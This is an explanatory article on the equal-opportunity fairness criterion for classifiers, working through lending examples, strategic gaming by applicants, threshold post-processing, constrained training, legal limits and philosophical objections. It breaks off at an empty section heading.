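# Equal opportunity in classification, and how applicants who game the rule can break it

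## Classifiers, error rates and applicants who respond to the rule

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into classes using recorded facts about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and employers and universities use them to sift applications. A classifier can make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, so computer scientists have proposed several tests of whether it is fair. One of the best known, equal opportunity, requires that people who merit acceptance have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually apply these tests to past records, as if the people in them would have looked the same under any rule. But applicants can find out what a rule rewards and change what the institution sees, so a classifier that was fair on the records may then treat the groups differently.

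### Reading a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, of whom 100 would repay a loan and 100 would default. The true outcome, Y, is 1 for applicants who would repay, who count as qualified, and 0 for those who would default. The lender cannot observe Y when it decides, so it combines features such as income, existing debts and past payments into a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores go with a greater likelihood of repayment. The lender accepts everyone who scores at or above a threshold of 60 and rejects the rest.

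Real credit scoring has the same parts. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. Their true outcome was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They cite a threshold of 620, which is common for prime-rate loans.

Every applicant in the example ends up in one of four cells:

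| | Lender accepts | Lender rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified (would repay) | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives | 100 |
| Unqualified (would default) | 25 false positives | 75 true negatives | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the lender accepts, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts, here 0.25. In both terms, "positive" means only that the lender accepts the person.

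Moving the threshold moves both rates in the same direction. The next table groups the same 200 people by score. Its last two columns give the two rates if the lender sets its threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Score | Qualified | Unqualified | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | 20 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 70–79 | 25 | 7 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 60–69 | 25 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 50–59 | 15 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
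| 40–49 | 10 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Below 40 | 5 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping the threshold from 60 to 50 brings in 15 more people who repay and 20 more who default. The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs the lender. If lending to someone who defaults costs as much as rejecting someone who would repay, the best rule accepts anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds one half. This is a standard result, set out in *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. In the table, that puts the threshold at 60, since 25 of the 40 people in the 60–69 band repay but only 15 of the 35 in the 50–59 band do. For most lenders, a default costs more than a lost customer. Hardt and colleagues considered a lender that makes money only where fewer than 18% of borrowers default, which implies that a bad loan costs it about 4.6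 times (82/18) as much as turning away a good payer. Of the thresholds in the table, such a lender would choose 80.

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal processing) shows all these options on one graph. The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate and the vertical axis is the true-positive rate. Each threshold gives one point: (0.03, 0.20), then (0.10, 0.45), and so on up to (1, 1). An uninformative score would trace the diagonal, because the lender would accept qualified and unqualified people at equal rates. The area under the curve, about 0.78 here, equals the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant outscores a randomly chosen unqualified one.

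Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, A and B, defined by a trait such as race, sex, religion or disability. American law treats these as protected categories because people have long been treated unjustly because of them. Of the 100 qualified applicants, 50 are in each group, and the lender accepts 40 from A and 30 from B. The overall TPR is still 0.70, but it is 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B. Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same TPR.

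This comparison makes sense even if the groups contain different shares of qualified people. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give a loan example in which 40 of the 60 people in one group would repay, against 20 of the 40 in the other. The model approves 28 of the 40 and 8 of the 20, so the TPRs are 0.7 and 0.4. Among people who would default, 8 of 20 in the larger group get a loan, against 4 of 20 in the smaller group. This gap in the FPR does not violate equal opportunity, which concerns only the qualified.

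### Applicants who see the rule and respond

All of these numbers are calculated as if applicants did not change. The theory behind them represents a population as a fixed probability distribution. *Classification* acknowledges that human populations do change, sometimes rapidly, and that a prediction can prompt actions that alter the outcome being predicted.

Researchers on spam filtering met the problem early, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the current filter. Much of the early work assumed the worst case, an adversary whose only aim is to hurt the filter. Other models had both sides choose simultaneously, without knowing the other's move. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected that a spammer wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, and that a spammer can probe a filter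 before writing the next message. They modelled the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it before replying. The email provider commits to a filter, and the senders then alter their messages, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, preprint 2015, published 2016) applied this order of play to decisions about people. An institution, called the Jury, publishes a classifier. An applicant, called the Contestant, knows the classifier and may change their features before the decision, at a cost. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct about the applicant's original features, while the applicant wants to be accepted without too high a cost. This is still the standard definition, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses it with the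 same two players.

Hardt and colleagues give two reasons why an institution would publish its rule. The rule is hard to keep secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions, and regulation sometimes requires openness. Assuming that applicants know the full rule is still pessimistic, since credit card companies, for example, do not fully disclose their security measures.

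The applicant's choice comes down to a subtraction. In the notation of Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, a person with features x who presents features x′ instead gets

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change, measured in units of what acceptance is worth. The x′ that makes this difference largest is the person's best response. Someone whom the lender already accepts has no reason to pay anything. Someone whom it would reject pays for the cheapest change that wins acceptance, provided the price is below 1, and otherwise stays put.

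Many papers describe the limit as a budget instead. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021), an applicant can present any features whose cost is at most B. The gaming budget B can stand for what acceptance is worth to the applicant or for what the applicant can afford.

With a single score the whole response reduces to one line. Suppose an applicant's budget is enough to add up to m points. An applicant with honest score s gets in whenever s + m ≥ t, which is the same as

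s ≥ t − m.

So a published threshold t works like a threshold of t − m applied to honest scores. This effective threshold is the lowest honest score from which an applicant can still reach acceptance. Estornell and colleagues prove a general version for any cost that rises with the distance moved. Hardt and colleagues write the effective threshold as s − 2 because they score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, which makes acceptance worth 2 more than rejection to the applicant.

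Suppose that, in the lender example, a loan is worth 500 dollars to each applicant and each extra point costs 50 dollars to obtain, so m = 10. The lender publishes a threshold of 60, but its effective threshold is 50. The 35 people whose honest scores are between 50 and 59 all move up to 60. Nobody else moves, because those at 60 or above already qualify and those below 50 would have to spend more than the loan is worth to them. The TPR rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the FPR from 0.25 to 0.45, so the lender has moved to a different point on the ROC curve for honest scores without changing its rule. The number of correct decisions falls from 145 to 140. The score also becomes less informative, as the share of applicants with scores in the sixties who would repay falls from about 63% (25 of 40) to 53% (40 of 75).

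Real scores combine many features, some cheaper to change than others. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) works out how applicants respond when the score is a weighted sum and each feature has a fixed price per unit. Applicants who move spend only on the feature that adds the most points per dollar, and they stop exactly at the threshold. If one feature adds 3 points per unit at 150 dollars a unit and another adds 1 point per unit at 100 dollars, an applicant with 500 dollars to spend can gain 10 points from the first but only 5 from the second, so m is 10. The institution again faces a simple shift of its threshold.

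Hardt and colleagues show that this picture holds for separable costs, where the cost of a change is a value that depends only on the new state minus a value that depends only on the old one. When costs can take any form, even approximating the institution's best rule closely is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The picture also assumes that people calculate well. Milli and colleagues concede that individuals are unlikely to play exact best responses, so t − m is best read as the limit of what gaming can do for an applicant with a given budget. Some people below the published threshold will not try to game the rule, and others will try and fall short.

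The example also assumed that m is the same for everybody. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, any given change is at least as hard for a member of the disadvantaged group B as for a member of the advantaged group A, whether the difficulty is financial or not, and the institution must publish one rule for both groups. When m differs between the groups, a single published threshold has the effect of a different threshold for each group.

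### Gaming and improvement

So far, the 35 people who moved up to 60 have changed only their scores, and those who would have defaulted still default. This is gaming, which means changing the classifier's inputs without becoming more qualified. Hardt and colleagues illustrate it with a finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This isn't dishonest, and their definition of gaming covers only tactics within the rules. Estornell and colleagues also count misreporting, for instance of income or the number of dependants. The difference hardly matters for the error rates, because Y stays the same either way.

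Improvement means changing one's features by becoming more qualified. A borrower who learns to manage money and pays down debts gets a better score and is also more likely to repay. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction precise by asking what a person's true outcome, Y, would have been if their features had been different. A change in features that alters the prediction is gaming if it leaves Y the same and improvement if it also raises Y.

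The same act can be either improvement or gaming. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who start contributing to get hired are improving. But if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, these applicants are changing only their records. A company that has only the correlation in its past data cannot tell which is true.

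The choice between the two assumptions changes how the TPR is calculated. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that applicants who acquire new features become as likely to repay as people who had those features all along. Suppose six in ten applicants with an honest score of 60 repay. Then 21 of the 35 movers would repay, compared with 15 under pure gaming. There would also be 106 qualified people instead of 100, so both the numerator and the denominator of the TPR would change. Most work on fairness under gaming keeps Y fixed, which is the harsher assumption about applicants' behavior.

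Gaming is not always harmful. Of the 35 applicants who moved, 15 were qualified people whom the lender would otherwise have wrongly rejected, so buying ten points corrected the lender's mistake. Miller and colleagues note that calling gaming bad and improvement good usually reflects the viewpoint of whoever runs the system.

Equal opportunity compares true-positive rates across groups, so it counts those corrected mistakes separately for each group. A naive institution sets its rule as if nobody gamed. It measures the true-positive rates of groups A and B on ungamed records and adjusts the rule until they match. Once it publishes the rule, applicants respond, and some can raise their scores by more points than others, so the two rates may no longer match.

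## What equal opportunity requires and how a classifier is made to meet it

In their 2016 paper on credit scores, Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and a stricter criterion, equalised odds, to replace an older one called demographic parity. All three compare how often a classifier accepts people from different groups, but they count different people. Write Ŷ = 1 when the lender accepts an applicant, and G for the applicant's group. Equal opportunity requires

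Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

In words, the two groups have the same true-positive rate. Equalised odds adds the same condition for people with Y = 0, so the false-positive rates must match too. Demographic parity ignores Y and requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B),

which means that the lender accepts the same share of each group. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines. Under that rule, every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group.

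### The three criteria on one set of applicants

The 200 applicants from the lender example can show where the criteria differ. Suppose group A has 90 of them and group B has 110, and 50 people in each group would repay. This table gives the number of people in each group who score at or above each threshold.

| Threshold | A: qualified (of 50) | A: unqualified (of 40) | B: qualified (of 50) | B: unqualified (of 60) |
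|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 70 | 30 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| 60 | 40 | 7 | 30 | 18 |
| 50 | 45 | 12 | 40 | 33 |
| 40 | 50 | 25 | 45 | 45 |

A threshold of 60 for everyone gives true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60, as before. The next table compares that rule with three others, each meeting one of the criteria. The last column gives the total number of qualified people the lender rejects and unqualified people it accepts.

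| Rule | Share accepted (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 52%, 44% | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.18, 0.30 | 55 |
| Demographic parity: about 61 for A, 57 for B | 50%, 50% | 0.78, 0.66 | 0.15, 0.37 | 56 |
| Equal opportunity: 60 for A, 50 for B | 52%, 66% | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.18, 0.55 | 60 |
| Equalised odds: 50 for B; in A, everyone at 70 or above and a random half of the rest | 69%, 66% | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.55 | 75 |

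Under demographic parity the lender accepts half of each group, but a qualified person is still more likely to get a loan in group A. Equal opportunity closes that gap, but leaves people who would default about three times as likely to get a loan if they belong to group B. Equalised odds closes the second gap as well, in this case by lending to many more people in group A who would default.

A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would accept 56% of group A and 45% of group B. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds but violate demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly for this reason. They also objected that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, as long as it accepted the same share of each. This could happen by accident if the lender had little data on the second group.

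Leaving group membership out of the data does not guarantee any of the three. The first rule in the table does not use an applicant's group, yet its true-positive rates still differ by 20 points. Other features can also reveal the group, which is why Hardt and colleagues dismissed "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective.

### One threshold per group

Their own method is a form of post-processing, in which the lender keeps its existing score and changes only how it turns scores into decisions. The lender needs past records of scores, outcomes and group membership to set the rule, and each new applicant's score and group to apply it.

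The lender first draws an ROC curve for each group, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. In the example, group A's curve passes through (0.10, 0.60) and (0.18, 0.80). Group B's passes through (0.10, 0.30), (0.30, 0.60) and (0.55, 0.80). B's curve is lower because the score is worse at telling that group's good payers from its defaulters.

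Next, the lender picks a true-positive rate, say 0.80, and draws a horizontal line at that height. The line crosses A's curve at the point for a threshold of 60 and B's curve at the point for a threshold of 50. Together, those two thresholds satisfy equal opportunity.

Any other common rate would also satisfy equal opportunity, so the lender looks for the one that costs it least. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the lender chooses 0.80, which leads to 60 mistakes, compared with 77 at 0.30 (thresholds of 80 and 70), 62 at 0.60, and 67 at 0.90. If a default cost one and a half times as much as a wrongly rejected customer, the best of these rates would be 0.60.

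A finely graded score offers far more than four candidates, but the lender doesn't have to try them all. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost is a convex function of the common rate, so it falls to a minimum and then rises. The lender can therefore use ternary search: compare two rates, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat.

Equal opportunity needs no randomisation here because it fixes only the height on the graph. If each curve is continuous, a horizontal line will meet each of them at a point that corresponds to a definite threshold. When many applicants share the same score, the curve has gaps and the match may be only approximate. Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point, and two ROC curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. The lender can still satisfy it by making some decisions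 about the better-predicted group at random, which moves that group below its own curve. Hardt and colleagues do this with two thresholds. People above the upper one always get a loan, people below the lower one never do, and those in between get one with a set probability. In the table above, the upper threshold for group A is 70 and the lower one is zero.

Under equalised odds, the highest true-positive rate achievable at any false-positive rate is therefore the one on the lowest of the groups' curves. Choosing different common rates would help the lender in the example only a little. With a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 in both groups, it would make 70 mistakes instead of 75. However, if the two curves have the same shape and differ only in which threshold produces each point, fixed thresholds can satisfy equalised odds too.

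When a lender has only yes-or-no predictions and no score, it usually has to make some decisions at random to meet even equal opportunity. Starting from a threshold of 60 for everyone, the lender could raise group B's true-positive rate to 0.80 by approving a random half of the group B applicants it had rejected. That would raise B's false-positive rate to 0.65, whereas lowering B's threshold to 50 would raise it to only 0.55.

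If the original score is the best possible prediction from the applicant's features and group, no rule that meets the criterion has a lower expected loss than the post-processed one, even a rule built directly from the raw features. If the score is close to the best possible, the post-processed rule is close to optimal. A poor score can still lead to a poor rule, and Hardt and colleagues recommend getting better features and more data before adjusting thresholds.

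### What the criteria cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on the 301,536 credit scores from 2003 described earlier, from the credit bureau TransUnion. They divided people into four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black. As before, their imaginary lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which matched a score of 620 in the whole sample. They worked out the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules.

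| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group's own break-even score | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, with equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, with equal shares accepted | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost this lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people had a much harder time qualifying than others under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, and an easier time under demographic parity. Equalised odds was expensive because the scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for any other group, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. Under equalised odds, the lender also lent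 more cautiously, so good payers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

Demographic parity costs the lender the most of the three criteria here, although it cost the least in the small example, so the ranking depends on the population. When repayment rates differ widely between groups, the lender must depart further from the loans it would choose in order to accept the same share of each group.

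The percentages are also a poor guide to what a bank would lose today. The scores are more than twenty years old, and the outcome was default on any account. At the 620 cutoff, the chance of that was 18%, compared with about 2% for default on an individual new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it showed the difference between their two criteria more clearly. They also treated every score as fixed, an assumption later researchers dropped when they used the same data to study gaming.

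The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* examines separate thresholds for applicants from low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. It reports that these applicants have less access to credit even when lenders use more sophisticated models. Separate thresholds can make access more equal among creditworthy applicants, at some cost to both lenders and borrowers.

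Auditors can also check whether error rates are equal across groups at every threshold, not only the one in use. The textbook chapter *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring* describes a test that Hurlin and colleagues proposed in 2026. The test compares the whole distribution of scores between groups, separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. If the distributions match, equalised odds holds at every threshold. Hardt and colleagues had already defined equalised odds for scores in this way, but their post-processing doesn't require scores to meet that definition. The difference matters once applicants game the rule, because gaming shifts the effective threshold, and rates that are equal at one threshold may be unequal at another.

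### Building the constraint into training

A lender can also impose the criterion while it trains the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues do this by reducing the fair problem to a series of ordinary ones, hence the name "reductions". For equal opportunity, and leaving out the small violations that the method tolerates, the quantity to minimise is

error + λ_A (TPR_A − TPR) + λ_B (TPR_B − TPR),

where TPR without a subscript is the rate for all qualified people together. Each λ is a price on a group's departure from the overall rate. It is positive for a group above that rate and negative for a group below it.

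Suppose the first classifier has true-positive rates of 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B, and the penalty for rejecting a qualified person is 1 in both groups. The method then raises the penalty for group B, perhaps to 1.3, and lowers it for group A to 0.7. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a new classifier with these penalties, and the method measures the gap in true-positive rates and adjusts the penalties again. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player picks classifiers to make the total penalty small and the other sets the penalties to make it large. Over many rounds, the players' average choices approach a point where neither can gain much by changing.

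The result is a collection of classifiers, each with a probability. For every applicant, the lender draws one according to these probabilities and follows its decision. A lender that wants a single fixed rule can instead train one classifier for each penalty in a grid and keep the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. This may reduce accuracy or leave a small gap between groups. The grid also becomes too large to search when there are more than a few groups.

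Training requires knowing each person's group, because the costs depend on it. The finished rule can classify people without that information if the developer leaves group membership out of the features. Post-processing with separate thresholds always needs a person's group to make a decision.

Agarwal and colleagues compared post-processing with the reductions method on four data sets, covering income (48,842 people), reoffending (7,918), passing the bar exam (20,649) and occupation in the Netherlands (60,420). They trained on three quarters of each data set, tested on the rest, and tried both demographic parity and equalised odds. Post-processing made the gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a similar gap. Those extra errors are consistent with Hardt and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on a nearly optimal score.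 Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the relative increase in error was largest on the Dutch data.

The experiments did not test equal opportunity by itself, although the method covers it. Every algorithm also used the person's group as a feature, so that post-processing would not have an advantage. The results therefore don't show how well the method works when the final rule does not use group.

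Blindness probably makes the task harder, because a blind rule can favour qualified people in group B only through features that differ between the groups. In the lender example, where the score is the only feature, retraining would not help because A's true-positive rate is higher than B's at every threshold in the table. Only a rule that largely ignored the score could equalize the two rates.

Developers can use both approaches without implementing them from scratch. Agarwal and colleagues published theirs as Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that now also includes post-processing and can compute a model's error rates for each group.

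### Whether separate thresholds are legal

American law often forbids a lender or employer from using different thresholds for groups A and B. It distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more without adequate justification. Separate thresholds by race or sex are a plain case of disparate treatment, even if their purpose is to reduce a disparate impact.

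In lending, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other things. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the act, bars lenders from considering any of these characteristics when they assess creditworthiness. However, a scoring system may favour applicants aged 62 or older, according to the CFPB's commentary, so a lower threshold for them could be lawful. Special purpose credit programmes may also reserve loans for a disadvantaged class. ECOA does not list neighbourhood income, so thresholds like those in the Philadelphia study don't openly use a prohibited characteristic.

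The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the "effects test" for disparate impact that had been part of Regulation B since 1977. The agency argued that ECOA's text prohibits discrimination without mentioning the effects of a policy. It was also concerned that liability for effects pushes lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing policies. The rule also adds restrictions on special purpose programmes run by for-profit lenders.

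The CFPB's final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), which says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to stop the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' side. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second challenge.

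Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate impact, because the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under a separate statute, the Fair Housing Act. States can also add their own rules, and New Jersey adopted one in December 2025 that covers home lending and employment. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on this when Romero reported it.

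Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (U.S. Code, 2011) has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or apply "different cutoff scores", because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This describes post-processing almost exactly, though it is arguable whether a model that ranks CVs is a "test". Employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, so they may have to fix an unequal result without post-processing, the most direct method.

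A rule trained under a fairness constraint applies the same standard to everyone, which avoids the ban on different cutoffs for different groups. It still isn't clearly lawful, because the developer has used group membership in training, and the amended Regulation B still targets criteria that lenders apply "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". A court might find that intention in the constraint, or it might see the constraint as a way to choose the neutral rule with the smallest disparity.

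Many American lenders also lack the data for either method. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants about race, so those that check for disparities estimate it from proxies such as surnames and addresses. Some commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using proxies for this purpose.

The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses. It requires developers to examine their data for bias and, under strict conditions, lets them process sensitive information such as ethnicity to do so. It doesn't prescribe any of the three criteria, and its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in late 2026. Whether a European lender may use separate thresholds depends mainly on equality law, which distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination much as American law distinguishes disparate treatment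 from disparate impact. A lower threshold for one ethnic group or sex would normally count as direct discrimination against everyone else, unless it qualified as the limited positive action that the law permits.

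## The case for equal true-positive rates and the objections to it

Any imperfect classifier rejects some people it should accept. The case for equal opportunity is that this risk shouldn't depend on a person's group. This sounds hard to dispute, but it relies on five premises:

- The recorded outcome measures what matters.
- Wrongly rejecting qualified people is the harm to equalise.
- A fairness test should always let a perfect predictor pass.
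- The institution, not the applicants, should pay for poor prediction.
- Comparing group averages is enough.

All five are open to challenge, and equal true-positive rates can also conflict with other things that people want from a fair rule.

### Recorded outcomes and true ones

Equal opportunity protects people whose recorded outcome is good, so errors in the records affect whom it protects. Much of the debate concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Here release counts as acceptance, and a defendant who would not reoffend counts as qualified. Criminologists usually reverse these labels, so they use "false positive" for a defendant who gets a high-risk score but would not reoffend. In the terms used here, that defendant is a qualified person whom the classifier rejects.

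Courts observe reoffending only through arrests and convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. A model that learns from arrests can therefore overstate the risk that black defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and see no easy solution, though developers can instead predict arrests for violence, which researchers believe are less affected by the bias.

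Label bias doesn't always distort the true-positive rate. In the lender example, a threshold of 60 accepts 30 of group B's 50 qualified applicants, a TPR of 0.60. Suppose the records wrongly list 10 of the 50 as defaulters. If those 10 are typical, the lender accepted 6 of them, and the measured TPR is 24 out of 40, which is still 0.60. But if the lender rejected all 10, the measured TPR is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. The gap from group A's 0.80 then looks like 5 points when it is really 20. This could happen wherever the same prejudice affects both the score and the outcome, for instance if a manager's low opinion of some employees shapes both the references that a model uses and the performance ratings it predicts.

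A lender also never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Garg and colleagues note that this makes the TPR impossible to observe, although the lender can see what share of its borrowers repay. The credit scores from 2003 partly avoid the problem because they count default on any account, but that works only for people who had credit somewhere. Otherwise the lender has to estimate the missing outcomes or lend to some people it would normally reject.

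### Which mistakes do the harm

Equal opportunity counts only one kind of mistake, rejecting someone qualified. In lending, approving someone who then defaults can also hurt the applicant, through fees, penalties and worse access to credit. Lowering group B's threshold from 60 to 50 gives loans to 10 more people who repay and 15 more who default. If a default harms a borrower more than two-thirds as much as a loan helps a borrower who repays, group B as a whole is worse off.

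In criminal justice, a wrong acceptance mostly harms other people. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone harmless. A defender of equal opportunity can answer that these costs should determine how strict the rule is, but that harmless defendants in every group should still face the same risk of detention.

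What equal opportunity requires also depends on how a score is used. Chouldechova mentions a risk score that American federal courts use to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A high score brings a benefit in this case, so the people with a complaint are those who will reoffend but get low scores. Equal opportunity would then mean equal detection rates among future reoffenders, whereas for bail it concerns people who would not reoffend.

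If both mistakes matter, equalised odds is the obvious alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes another, from the philosophers Babic and Johnson King. They think fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as evidence that the decision maker doesn't. With a threshold of 60 for everyone, the lender makes 7 false positives and 10 false negatives in group A (a ratio of 0.7), and 18 and 20 in group B (0.9). Under equal opportunity, group B's ratio rises to 3.3 (33 to 10), so by this measure the correction makes matters much worse.

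### What a perfect predictor shows

A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity, but it violates demographic parity when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for this reason.

A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity, which is a good reason to prefer equal opportunity to demographic parity, but not to anything else. A perfect predictor also satisfies equalised odds, and everyone it accepts is qualified, whichever group they belong to. The argument depends on accurate records too. If the recorded outcomes are biased against group B, a perfect predictor of them will reproduce the bias and still satisfy equal opportunity.

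Equal opportunity also shares demographic parity's other weakness, that a lender can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The lender could keep its threshold of 60 for group A and approve a random 80% of group B. Both TPRs would be 0.80, but 48 of group B's 60 defaulters would get loans, compared with 33 under a threshold of 50. The criterion permits this, and only the cost of the extra defaults discourages the lender from doing it.

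### Who pays for poor prediction

When a score predicts repayment poorly for a small group, a lender with no fairness constraint may find it cheapest to reject most of the group, including many good payers. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to accept the same share of good payers as in other groups, and so takes on more defaulters. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who can reduce it by investing in better prediction.

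The lender example illustrates how large the incentive might be. Equal opportunity raises the number of mistakes from 55 to 60. If the lender could buy data that made its score as accurate for group B as for group A, it would make about 38 mistakes with or without the constraint. The data would prevent 17 mistakes without the constraint and 22 with it, so the constraint makes the data about 30% more valuable. Under equalised odds, which leads to 75 mistakes, the data would prevent 37.

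Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unequal information. Their model of violent reoffending, built from records in Broward County, Florida, ranked risk slightly more accurately among black defendants than among white defendants (the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 and 0.75, respectively). Yet among defendants who did not reoffend violently, black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to exceed the threshold for detention, and better data about them would not necessarily close that gap.

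Throwing data away can equalize error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into ever larger subgroups and assigned everyone in a subgroup that subgroup's average risk. Fewer black defendants then exceeded the threshold, and the error rates became equal when the area under the curve had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

But that experiment used a single threshold for everyone. An institution that can set a separate threshold for each group never gains by discarding information to meet equal opportunity, because it could always reproduce the cruder rule from the better score. The perverse incentive therefore applies to institutions that must use the same threshold for everyone, as American law often requires.

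### Averages and the people behind them

Equal opportunity compares two group averages, which can match even when some individuals do badly. With thresholds of 60 for group A and 50 for group B, a group B applicant who scores 55 gets a loan and a group A applicant with the same score doesn't. Yet the group A applicant is more likely to repay. In that score band, 5 of 10 people in group A would repay, compared with 10 of 25 in group B.

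This conflicts with individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and others proposed in 2012. It requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. Hardt and colleagues object that a suitable measure of similarity is hard to find in practice. The choice of measure matters in the example because two people with the same score may have different chances of repaying.

Averages can also hide a disadvantaged subgroup. Suppose an employer has 25 qualified applicants in each of four categories and accepts 15 black women, 25 black men, 25 white women and 15 white men. The TPR is 0.80 for black applicants, white applicants, women and men, but only 0.60 for black women and for white men. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) lists it among the complications of combining several protected traits.

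An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), makes a similar point about criminal records. Two groups can have equal error rates overall but unequal ones among people with similar records, so somebody has to decide how fine the comparison should be. Finer comparisons reveal more of these differences but leave fewer people in each subgroup, which makes the estimated rates less reliable.

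### The conflict with equal precision

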